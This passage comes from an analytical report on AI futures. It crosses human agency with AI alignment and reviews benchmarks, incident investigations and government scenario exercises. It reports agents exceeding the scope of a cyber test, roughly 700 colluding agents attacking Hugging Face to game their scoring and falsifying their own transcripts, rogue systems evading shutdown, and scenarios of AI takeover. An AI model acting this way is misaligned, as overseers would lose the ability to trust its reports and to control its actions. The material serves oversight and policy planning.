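Researchers have tried to measure at least part of what the agency axis describes. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. They tested whether 25 AI models behaved in six ways that should support it:

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
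|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, and has to trade it off against an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a dense paragraph with one false statement in it | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and promises to act on the answer | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help with a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
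| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but leaves out something crucial | 24.2% |

For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages from simulated users and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000 and selected 500 that differed widely. Another OpenAI model, o3, then marked each response out of ten, deducting points for specific faults. For example, a model lost seven points for giving the final answer to a student who had asked for guidance. On one statistics question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked the student guiding questions, suggested an experiment and scored ten, while the older Claude 3 Haiku explained everything directly and scored zero.

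The averages leave out large differences between behaviors. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. But on asking clarifying questions, twelve older models scored under 10%, while four of the latest scored between 62% and 81%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use now. They do suggest that a general increase in ability won't determine where a country ends up on the agency axis.

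Sturgeon and colleagues also asked 468 people to assess 900 of the responses. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The o3 model's scores agreed moderately with the average human score (0.58), and better than an individual person's scores agreed with the average of the other people's (0.32). This is some reassurance about using a model to score the responses, but it also means that people differ a good deal over what supports agency, even when they are given the same response and a list of possible faults.

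Scoring well on the benchmark can conflict with some definitions of alignment, such as obedience to the user. In the tests on important decisions, such as whether to quit a job, the simulated user asks the model to decide and gives a reason, such as stress. A model that hands the decision back scores well for agency but has disobeyed the user. xAI's models did well on the four behaviours that are mostly compatible with following instructions, and worst on the two that most require pushing back. A planner who measured agency with this benchmark and defined alignment as obedience would therefore build a conflict between the axes into their definitions. Defining alignment as serving the user's interests would remove much of that conflict, because handing back such a decision may well serve those interests.

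A larger problem is that the tests measure how assistants behave, not how that behaviour affects people. Each test is one English message from a simulated user, so no real person makes a decision or learns anything. Sturgeon and colleagues call for randomised trials to find out whether the behaviours affect real people, and discourage developers from treating the scores as an objective measure of agency. The tests also cover only agency in daily life, so every assistant in a country could score 100% even if the country's parliament passed whatever laws AI systems drafted.

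### Measuring alignment

Alignment looks easier to measure, since testers can give an AI system a task with clear limits and see whether it stays within them. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, charts real incidents on two axes, deceptiveness and overreach. Overreach is how far an AI agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by breaking out of a closed test environment. On this chart, alignment has at least two dimensions. An agent may break a rule openly, or stay within its task and lie about how it did it, and a single alignment axis has to combine these two kinds of misbehaviour somehow.

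A test like this still needs a threshold. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often the model does this in ordinary use. A system that stays within bounds in 79% of runs could count as mostly aligned, but if it controlled a power grid, even one run in a thousand outside those bounds might be too many.

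An AI system may cause no catastrophe because it can't, because it doesn't try, or because somebody stops it, and only the second of these is alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if some misalignment turned up anyway.

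Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, and that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They considered Anthropic's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version lowered their opinion of its monitoring.

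The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. The review is therefore an informed second opinion rather than an independent investigation. Its reasoning still matters a lot for the matrix, because its low estimate rests mainly on the limited capabilities of the models of July 2026. If a model causes no serious harm because it isn't capable of it, that doesn't show that the model is aligned. Transformative AI would by definition be far more capable, so the main reason for the low estimate would no longer apply. A planner can't take the absence of serious incidents in 2026 as evidence that the world is heading for the aligned column.

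Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether a more capable AI system would try to weaken human control or seize it. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made a model better behaved or merely good at the benchmark. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that its models may realise they are being tested more often than the company believes.

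### Definitions that a team can apply

A usable definition of either axis needs to state whose agency or goals it concerns, where the threshold lies, on what date it applies, and what observation would settle the matter. Here is how the government planning for 2040 might fill these in. The numbers are invented:

| | Human agency | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Whose? | The country's citizens, acting through parliament | The ministries that use the AI systems, within national law |
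| Threshold for "kept" or "aligned" | Staff can put a new law into effect within a month without AI | AI systems exceed their authority in at most one run in 10,000, and never cause irreversible harm by doing so |
| Date | 31 December 2040 | 31 December 2040 |
| Observable test | Each year, auditors pick two public services without notice and have staff run them under changed rules | Outside testers set realistic tasks without announcing them and inspect everything the systems did |

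These definitions settle most of the arguments about the three cases. If a dictator takes over the ministries, abolishes parliament and makes the AI surveillance lawful, the country is in "aligned, agency lost". If the law lets patients refuse treatment, the ward system that overrides a patient's refusal is misaligned, but the public's agency is unaffected. The factory manager doesn't work for a ministry, so the team would have to extend the definition to private users or admit that the scenario leaves them out. The patient could rightly object that the definition of agency ignores a choice about their own body, so a team that measures agency at the level of parliament should record losses in daily life separately.

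The date matters because agency can change after the threshold year. For example, staff might pass the audit in 2040 and retire in 2042 without training replacements. If the threshold is vague, people who give a quadrant different probabilities may just have different outcomes in mind.

The tests are the weakest part. AI systems might recognise when they are being tested and behave better than usual. An audit of public services can show that people can take over from AI, but not whether their wishes are still their own. Bales notes that AI systems could influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and want. A survey wouldn't reliably detect that, because people whose wishes had changed might honestly report that they were getting what they wanted.

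## What happens in each of the four futures?

The closest published description of all four futures is the essay about whether humans can say no to AI and whether AI can say no to humans. The Imagining the Digital Future Center attributes it to the futurist Jamais Cascio. Rainie and Anderson (2024) published it with more than 150 other responses in *Experts Imagine the Impact of Artificial Intelligence by 2040*.

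Cascio thinks "Careful Choices", where both people and AI can refuse, is the healthiest outcome, because institutions would probably be most open there. In "AI as Infrastructure", people can refuse but AI can't. AI systems there resemble corporations, which have a lot of influence but remain largely subject to human choices, including biased ones. In "Angel on the King's Shoulder", AI can refuse but most people can't. Cascio calls this a benevolent dictatorship, in which rulers use AI as an ethical guide. Cascio thinks it would best fit a world making desperate decisions about the climate. "And Then It Got Worse", where neither can refuse, would probably make only a few people happy.

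The ability to refuse a wrongful order is only one part of alignment. The hospital system that sent patients home too early never received a wrongful order, so the ability to refuse one would not have helped. A system could also refuse every illegal order while pursuing a legal aim that nobody intended. But refusal is easier to write into law than alignment as a whole, and Cascio points out that refusal doesn't require AGI. Cascio also doubts that companies would build it in without legal pressure, which would probably come only after an awful event that a refusal could have prevented.

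The descriptions below use the definition of alignment from the opening grid. Agency covers both the public's control over its institutions and people's choices in daily life.

### Aligned, agency kept

This future requires AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and it also requires power to be spread widely. Otherwise, AI will end up serving the intentions of a few people. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of hopeful proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the assumptions behind several of them. In one group of proposals, AI creates so much wealth that fighting over it is no longer worthwhile. This works only if nobody can impose their will on everyone else, and if defending what one has requires fewer resources than taking what others have. Another group relies on people's right to leave a community if they dislike how it uses AI and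 join a different one.

The Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, published two routes to a future of this kind in 2025. In the "Tool AI" route, developers concentrate on powerful but controllable systems with limited agency, and try to get most of the benefits of AGI without building it. In the "d/acc" route, many separate groups develop the technology, so no single group dominates. *Mapping Positive Visions* describes a vision close to Tool AI, in which developers build tutors and thinking aids rather than autonomous agents, and people still deliberate and make the decisions.

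Patients in such a country might ask an AI system to compare five treatments, then decide for themselves to take the one it ranks second because it lets them stay at home. Government could resemble "Democratic AI", an entry in the brainstormed list *60+ Possible Futures*, in which AI proposes policies and predicts their results, everyone has one vote, and AI carries out only what a majority supports. In another entry, "Human retirement", AI does all existing economic tasks and everyone gets a fair share of the goods. People there would have plenty of choice in their daily lives, but whether they kept control of their institutions would depend on who could cut off their share.

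*AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises a similar future from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). In his Egalitarian Utopia, humans, cyborgs and uploads (human minds running on computers) live together peacefully because they have abolished property and guaranteed everyone an income.

The main reason for doubt is that nobody has explained convincingly how the world would get there and stay there. David Duvenaud, who helped organise a workshop on the subject in July 2025, said afterwards in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that no one had yet proposed an especially plausible course of events in which society respects human interests after AGI. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* says more bluntly that the best plan so far is basically to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold. The announcement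 of a third workshop, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, shows that researchers were still asking in May 2026 which good states might be stable.

Competition is a large part of the difficulty. At the 2025 workshop, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued that technological competition can push states to cut protections for their own citizens. A country that lets its people overrule AI may well fall behind one that doesn't. Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, for example when only two states compete. That is somewhat reassuring, but the world has more than two states. Protecting welfare also wouldn't necessarily preserve agency, since a government could find it useful to keep its citizens healthy and comfortable long after it stopped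 consulting them.

*Mapping Positive Visions* identifies a related gap in the proposals. Most describe a stable end state but skip the transition to it, when AI is advancing quickly, the new institutions are only partly built, and everyone has a reason to take what they can before the promised abundance arrives. A government planning for 2040 would probably spend most of its time in that transition.

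### Aligned, agency lost

This future can come about without any AI system malfunctioning. People may hand over decisions one at a time because AI makes them better, faster or more cheaply. Or a small group may align a powerful system to its own interests and rule everyone else, which *60+ Possible Futures* calls "Powergrab with AI". Those rulers would have more agency than anyone in history, so "low agency" describes only the rest of the population.

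Delegation alone doesn't put a country in this quadrant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and the rules. Under its test, people are permanently disempowered when they have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. If an AI system ran the economy under a contract that parliament could really end, the country would count as "agency kept", but it probably wouldn't if ending the contract would cut off its electricity.

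Government might look much as it does now. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario, set around 2049, in which democracy survives in form but not in substance. Officials still approve recommendations, but power has moved to the systems that produce them, and no human can follow how those systems reach their results. The paper also describes an economy in which AI infrastructure absorbs the investment while the sectors that serve people run short of capital. If no developer or user intended that, the economic half of the scenario belongs under "misaligned, agency lost", even though the political half fits here.

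Conversations with Anthropic's Claude give some early signs of what daily life might be like. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million of them for exchanges that could weaken people's ability to run their own lives. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but the rates were much higher on personal subjects such as relationships. In some cases Claude wrote personal messages that users appear to have sent word for word. In others it passed firm moral judgement on people who weren't part of the conversation.

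These figures measure potential rather than actual loss, and most of the conversations were harmless by this standard. More worryingly, users gave higher ratings to exchanges with greater potential for disempowerment, and these exchanges became more common over time. If a company trains its assistant to earn approval, the assistant could become more aligned with what users want in the moment but worse for their agency.

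Tegmark describes two versions of this future. In Benevolent Dictator, everybody knows that AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. In Protector God, AI steps in only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists. Cascio's Angel on the King's Shoulder belongs here too, although human rulers remain in charge of it.

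Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives probably the best reason to doubt that people would lose agency gradually, as they do in scenarios such as Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment. In such scenarios, every feedback loop reinforces the loss of influence, and nobody organises to stop it. Historically, people have reacted to new technology by forming movements, demanding laws and fighting each other over it. They also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it is failing, and fear of losing control to AI could likewise set off a major conflict before AI is capable of taking control. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

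This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth decline, but a weaker one to the idea that we end up in the same place. Resistance can fail, and unrest might push a government to adopt AI surveillance faster. Jedlička's history of weapons is not very reassuring either. It describes technology as opening a door that people can choose to go through, but between the mid-19th and mid-20th centuries they went through every door from the muzzle-loader to the atomic bomb. Resistance also depends on people objecting to what is happening to them, and the users in Sharma and colleagues' study seem to have liked it.

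### Misaligned, agency kept

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can control what they care about without directly controlling AI, so they could keep their agency even while AI systems pursue things that nobody intended. For example, a town controls its food supply if it can decide what it needs and get it, even if the AI system that runs the largest supermarket behaves badly.

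People in such a town need a working control loop, which is the ability to sense what is happening, decide how to respond, and intervene. They also need enough capacity to handle obstacles. A second supermarket would help, and so would inspectors who can read delivery records.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a small present-day example of such a loop. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents that were supposed to work separately, and had accidentally made some of their tasks impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could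 fool it, and they went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

People were still able to sense the problem, draw conclusions and start to intervene. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also published a report and promised to tighten its safeguards, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

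However, the agents did a lot of research into altering their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small-scale. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR couldn't explain why so many of the agents stopped at about the same time. The episode is therefore better evidence that people could investigate misbehaviour than that they could have halted it.

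In a society of this kind, courts and regulators would play a large part in overseeing AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, proposes that these agents act through companies called "A-corps". Each would have a human owner, who would have little reason to let an AI system spend the company's assets on its own aims. The paper accepts that A-corps could come to control a large part of the economy, but argues that people would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could also redistribute the gains, either to workers who had lost their jobs or to everyone. Daily life would probably involve a lot of checking. Banks might hold large payments overnight until a person had looked at them, and people might keep paper copies of anything important.

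Published scenarios for this quadrant differ in why AI does not take over. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* contains "Misaligned AI without Takeover", in which strong controls or some subtle argument keeps AI from seizing power. The author ranks it sixth-best of 12 outcomes and was less sure about it than about any other. In Tegmark's Enslaved God, humans confine a superintelligence (an AI system that outperforms people at every mental task) and live off its inventions. Tegmark's Libertarian Utopia may also belong here, since property rights rather than shared aims keep the peace between humans and superintelligences. In the "Far far away AI" of *60+ Possible Futures*, a partly aligned system leaves for another galaxy and interferes only if humans try to build a rival.

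*Mapping Positive Visions* includes a more formal version, in which humanity bargains with its AI successors and accepts a limited share of the universe in return for being left in peace. The survey also raises the objection that people couldn't trust the deal unless they could read the AI's mind, and if they could read it that well, they could probably have built an aligned AI instead.

*Stages of Survival*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum much used by AI safety researchers, objects to the quadrant more broadly. It calls a world where most AGIs are outside human control but humans still steer the future "implausible if not contradictory". Something would have to stop the AGIs from taking over. Competition between them might drive their profits to zero while humans kept control of taxation and law enforcement, leaving the AGIs unable to build up capital. Or they might fail to coordinate. The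 second explanation looks weak, because hundreds of the Hugging Face agents divided up the work and assigned each other tasks within days. The essay adds that some people would deliberately set AI systems free.

Strict control could itself be dangerous. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that a developing AGI might rebel because humans suppress it. The paper also cites the argument that even a brief period in which humans and AGI could harm each other could push them into competition or even war. This danger is more speculative, because it requires AI systems that tire of being controlled or at least act as if they do.

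Both objections are strongest for AI that is more capable than people at nearly everything. With weaker systems, "misaligned, agency kept" is ordinary, and it describes the summer of 2026 fairly well. A commenter on *Ranking the endgames* called the equivalent outcome "metastable at best", meaning it lasts only until something disturbs it, which seems about right. A government should probably treat this future as a phase and ask what it could do now to make the next one better.

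### Misaligned, agency lost

In the best-known route to this future, AI takes over by force. Tegmark's Conquerors decide that humans are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and get rid of them by a method humans don't understand. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak, describes a similar world called "Paperclipalypse", after the thought experiment about an AI system that turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

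A takeover can also leave people alive. In Tegmark's Zookeeper scenario, an AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In "Enslaving AI", a scenario in *60+ Possible Futures*, the AI still finds human labour useful and kills anyone who won't work. That scenario requires the narrow conditions that Bales sets out for forced labour. People might also be numerous and prosperous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows for people to keep formal authority after losing real influence, so there could still be elections, ministers and a budget, but none of them would affect what the AI systems did.

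People can also lose control without AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues argue that disruption is enough. Suppose faulty AI systems run a country's payments, power supply and food deliveries, and start to interfere with one another. Citizens can't get what they need, and nobody remembers how to run the services by hand, even though none of the systems has a plan to rule anybody or controls the country in any useful sense. A minister watching for a scheming superintelligence could easily miss this kind of failure.

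The quadrant's stability depends on how the world reaches it. A single superintelligence in charge might be very hard to remove, and *Ranking the endgames* predicts that its rule would be stable because most plausible superintelligences would have stable values. A breakdown that no AI system controls might not last. Survivors could relearn how to run the power stations, as in "Once-but-never-again AI" from *60+ Possible Futures*, where they switch off the AI that caused a catastrophe and never build another. If several AI systems compete, people might survive only as long as the systems that care about them hold the balance of power.

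A more basic problem is that the outcomes in this quadrant are too different to fit in one coherent scenario. *Ranking the endgames* lists an AI takeover that goes well for humans, perhaps because the AI's aims happen to be close enough to theirs, and ranks it seventh, just below "Misaligned AI without Takeover". The same quadrant also contains outcomes in which people would rather be dead. The preparations differ too. Spare generators and trained staff would help a country recover from a breakdown, but they would do nothing against Conquerors. A team that has time for a fifth story should probably write a second one for this quadrant.

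### Maps that use wellbeing instead

Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an interactive map, looks similar to an agency-by-alignment matrix. It shows 26 ways humans and AI might coexist, and readers can add eight routes to an AI takeover. The horizontal axis shows how much control humans keep, which is close to agency. The vertical axis shows how well humans fare, which is not the same as alignment.

Alignment concerns what AI systems pursue. Wellbeing is what people end up with once the AI's aims have combined with its abilities, the choices of whoever controls it, and a certain amount of luck. Aligned AI may therefore help to cause wellbeing, but it doesn't guarantee it, and people can do well without it:

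| Scenario | Who has control? | How do people fare? | Nearest quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent Dictator | AI | Most approve of their lives under it | Aligned, agency lost |
| Bad human actor | One person with an obedient AGI | That person destroys humanity | Aligned, agency lost |
| Enslaved God | The humans who confine the AI | Well or badly, depending on those humans | Misaligned, agency kept |
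| AI takeover with positive externalities | AI | Well | Misaligned, agency lost |
| Zookeeper | AI | Badly | Misaligned, agency lost |

The second scenario comes from *60+ Possible Futures*, and the fourth is the favourable takeover in *Ranking the endgames*. On Globaia's axes, Benevolent Dictator and the favourable takeover would be close together, since people have little control but live well in both. In Benevolent Dictator, people live well because the AI does what its makers wanted, while in the favourable takeover they live well because the AI's aims happen to resemble their own. More alignment research could make Benevolent Dictator more likely, but it would do little to bring about the favourable takeover.

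An agency-by-alignment matrix describes four futures, but someone still has to judge how good each one is. A map of wellbeing is still useful for deciding which futures are worth wanting. *Ranking the endgames* uses separate branches for whether researchers solve alignment, whether AI takes over, and whether people are better off than in 2025.

Globaia's two axes may also overlap. *Mapping Positive Visions* describes the view that agency is part of what makes a life go well, so a future where people have handed their decisions to perfectly aligned AI is worse for that reason alone. On this view, every low-control future belongs somewhat lower on the map. The traditional defence of the benevolent dictator, that people are happy under it, would not be enough to place it near the top.

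Tegmark's 12 scenarios have no axes, and sorting them into quadrants shows what a matrix leaves out. In the scenario 1984, a surveillance state bans superintelligence research. In Reversion, society gives up modern technology, and in Self-destruction, humanity kills itself by other means. Nobody builds a superintelligence in any of these three, so a matrix that assumes transformative AI has no obvious place for them. In Gatekeeper, a superintelligence has the sole goal of preventing another one while interfering as little as it can. It does what its makers wanted, and people are free to do anything except advance beyond a certain point. In Descendants, AI replaces humanity so gracefully that people feel like proud parents. Whether that AI was aligned depends on whether people wanted successors before it persuaded them.

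### Why counting scenarios doesn't work

Globaia concludes from how the points on its map cluster that "most scenarios involve surrendering control." That may be a fair description of the map, but it doesn't show how likely people are to surrender control. A traveller could list 20 ways to miss a plane, from a traffic jam to a lost passport, and only one way to catch it, yet most travellers catch their planes.

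The number of scenarios in a region depends on how finely the author divides it. *60+ Possible Futures* has one entry in which a conscious AI system turns people into paperclips and another in which an unconscious one does. A reader with no interest in machine consciousness would merge them, which would shorten the list of disasters without making disaster less likely. The list also separates a world under the US government's AI from one under the Chinese government's, and more entries could be added for other governments. A suggestion qualifies if the author thinks its probability is at least 0.01%, so one entry could easily be a thousand times as likely as another.

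The count may reflect the people who write scenarios more than the future itself. *Mapping Positive Visions* observes that people agree more easily on what counts as a disaster than on what counts as flourishing, and this probably makes bad futures easier to list.

Aaronson and Barak deliberately gave no probabilities for their five worlds, and noted that humanity could move from one to another. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus estimated the probabilities in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). They gave 29.9% to Futurama, 26.3% to AI-Dystopia and 18.3% to Singularia, which left about a quarter for AI-Fizzle and Paperclipalypse together. Giving each world an equal 20% chance would have made the probabilities depend on how the list was divided. If Aaronson and Barak had split Paperclipalypse into ten kinds of extinction, most of the worlds on their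 list would have ended in disaster, but forecasters would have had no reason to change their estimate of the chance of extinction.

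## How do institutions build and use AI scenarios?

Institutions mostly write AI scenarios to test their plans, and few attach likelihoods to them. The OECD and CFG have each produced a set. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight ways AGI could shift power between countries. The UK Government Office for Science updated its 2023 set in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which British departments can now use. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight team, published four scenarios, partly as comic strips, in *Foresight on AI* (February 2026). None of the five exercises crosses human agency with alignment, though most include both in some form.

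| Exercise | Axes or factors | Scenarios | Who took part | Horizon | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Safety and responsibility; inclusion and access | 4 | – | – | Compare priorities for global AI governance |
| CFG | Speed of AI progress; concentration of development | 5, with 10 endings | 20 experts without direct industry ties | About 2029 to 2032 | Help policymakers test policies |
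| Pavel and colleagues | Centralisation of AGI development; effect on geopolitical power | 8 | 26 interviewees, mainly AI experts | No fixed date | Prepare US policymakers for extreme outcomes |
| GO-Science | Six uncertainties | 5 | Staff from 13 departments and agencies, plus outside reviewers | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Give the whole government a shared baseline |
| Policy Horizons Canada | None | 4 | Officials and AI experts | No fixed date, though some items are set in 2035 | Question the assumptions of people who adopt or regulate AI |

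These scenario sets are less independent than they look. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, who both work on AI risk, advised CFG and GO-Science. Jeff Alstott of RAND advised CFG and was among the managers who supported Pavel and colleagues' report. CFG and GO-Science both have a scenario called Take-off in which AI systems can hide goals that they picked up in training. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two teams had consulted entirely different people.

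The teams also differed in whom they consulted. The Centre for Future Generations excluded experts with direct industry ties to keep commercial interests from affecting the result, whereas GO-Science took advice from Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Developers know things about unreleased systems that outsiders don't, but they have an interest in which dangers a government takes seriously. Neither team's list of experts includes many people whose jobs AI might replace. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which covers the earlier set of scenarios, does include a public engagement exercise, which partly provides the wider participation that Cairns and Wright want.

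### Where agency and alignment appear

The axes of the OECD's grid are priorities that governments can choose. Alignment would fall under safety and responsibility. Agency has no obvious place, because inclusion and access concern who can use AI and benefit from it, not who decides. A country where every household had excellent, reliable, free AI, and where parliament did nothing except pass what AI drafted, would do well on both axes. The OECD does want AI in its ideal scenario to be "human-centric", but a system can serve people's needs without leaving them any decisions. A reader could therefore mistake "aligned, agency lost" for the ideal.

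Pavel and colleagues focus on the power of states. They cross centralised and decentralised development with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. A United States that grew stronger while its citizens lost their say would count as a success on this grid. Alignment is a background assumption in the scenarios. In the scenario where a coalition of democracies leads, policymakers and developers make AGI reliable, which Pavel and colleagues call a significant assumption that researchers still debate. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap enough for many companies, states and other groups to build. They apply safety standards unevenly or not at all, and the risk of misaligned behaviour rises.

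GO-Science came closest to covering all four quadrants, apparently without meaning to. In 2023 it took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. Morphological analysis, a method for removing combinations that can't hold together, reduced these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update has six uncertainties, each with a scale from 1 to 5. Alignment is part of Security, along with human control, interpretability (how well people can understand a model's reasoning) and malicious use. The autonomy that people give AI is part of Adoption. The matches with quadrants below are approximate and do not come from GO-Science:

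| Scenario | Security | Adoption | Who decides? | Nearest quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 4 | 1 | People, who often give AI little access or autonomy | Aligned, agency kept |
| Augmented Growth | 5 | 4 | People, who stay "in the loop" for most tasks | Aligned, agency kept |
| Transformation Economy | 4 | 5 | People approve major decisions but override AI less and less | Aligned, agency lost |
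| Open Frontier | 2 | 3 | Mostly people, although some rogue systems evade shutdown | Misaligned, agency kept |
| Take-Off | 1 | 4 | People approve recommendations that they struggle to understand | Misaligned, agency lost |

Augmented Growth and Take-Off have the same Adoption score but opposite results for agency, so the level of AI use is a poor guide to whether people stay in control. The Security score is also an imperfect guide to alignment, because it can fall when criminals effectively use AI that follows their instructions. The least certain match is Transformation Economy, where people are still losing influence in 2030. GO-Science expects that loss to continue towards 2040 even if the systems remain secure. AI progress slows in Open Frontier, the only match for "misaligned, agency kept", which is consistent with the earlier suspicion that this quadrant suits weaker AI.

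Policy Horizons Canada built its scenarios without axes. Its team reviewed the literature, talked to officials and AI experts, and turned 20 earlier insights into scenarios with comics, letters and invented web pages. In one comic, a father asks his AI assistant to order pizza and find a coupon. He later learns that it traded his biometric data for the coupon. This is a small case of misalignment because the assistant did what he asked in a way he did not intend.

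In another comic, a woman applies for 22 flats and is instantly rejected each time. Software that landlords share has marked her down because her brother visits at night and her son has left toys outside. Landlords could press an "Override" button, but she has no idea what the problem is. GO-Science's scores would barely reflect such a loss of agency in daily life. But without axes, readers can't easily tell which futures the team left out. For example, none of the four scenarios includes AI systems seizing power.

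In CFG's study, agency and alignment help determine how a single scenario ends. The team began with 25 factors and kept nine, including "scalable alignment" but not human agency. Scalable alignment means that somebody knows how to reliably give AI systems their developer's goals even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. The two axes in the table are mainly a guide for readers, and Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) concede in *Advanced AI* that they are "not precisely defined".

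CFG's Take-off follows one storyline until early 2030, when AI systems run whole organisations and human leaders mostly approve what the systems recommend. In the ending called "The cognitive revolution", the systems broadly act in line with human welfare. Most countries introduce a basic income and many people partly withdraw from civic life, but by 2032 humanity has slowed progress to decide what kind of future it wants. In "Loss of control", drones kill dozens of political and corporate leaders in early 2032, and people discover that most advanced AI systems were never aligned. The systems have conflicting goals, so they negotiate a common successor, which confines the surviving humans to comfortable enclaves.

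People have handed over most decisions before the storyline splits. Alignment then largely determines whether they get any of them back.

### The case for other axes

The Centre for Future Generations chose factors that could change major decisions, such as where to invest billions or what to put in a treaty. It also wanted factors in the middle of the causal chain, so it rejected a public backlash against AI as too far upstream and job losses, which depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, as too far downstream. Human agency would probably also have been too far downstream, because it depends on what AI can do, who controls it and whether it is aligned.

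Pavel and colleagues chose their centralisation axis for a similar reason. American policy can affect it, for example through export controls on advanced chips. In general, policymakers can influence the path of AI development more directly than its outcome. They can fund a rival developer or block a merger, but they can't directly ensure that people still have agency in 2040.

This is a good reason, but it conflicts with testing policies, one of the main uses of scenarios. GO-Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios so that departments can test policies against them. If the American government treats centralisation as an axis, it can't cleanly test an export control in the "decentralised" scenarios, because the control might prevent those scenarios from happening. Pavel and colleagues also acknowledge that their axes affect each other. For instance, if training becomes cheaper,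 development spreads and any one country finds it harder to dominate.

Governments also differ in what they can influence. The US government has some control over how concentrated AGI development is, but a mid-sized democracy that buys its AI abroad has very little, so it may find human agency easier to influence than the path of development.

Axes that describe the path can also fail to distinguish the outcomes people care about most. Speed and concentration don't separate the two endings of Take-off, though one brings widespread prosperity and the other leaves 220 million humans alive in 2196. An institution could get the benefits of both approaches by building its stories from factors that governments can influence, then sorting the endings by agency and alignment.

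### Stress tests and signposts

For a stress test, also called wind-tunnelling, GO-Science advises teams to note what would help or hinder the policy in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what the team should start, stop or change today. Teams then look for actions that recur across scenarios and separate those they can take themselves from those that require persuading somebody else. They should at least end up with a revised plan, but it would take experiments to show whether they make better decisions afterwards.

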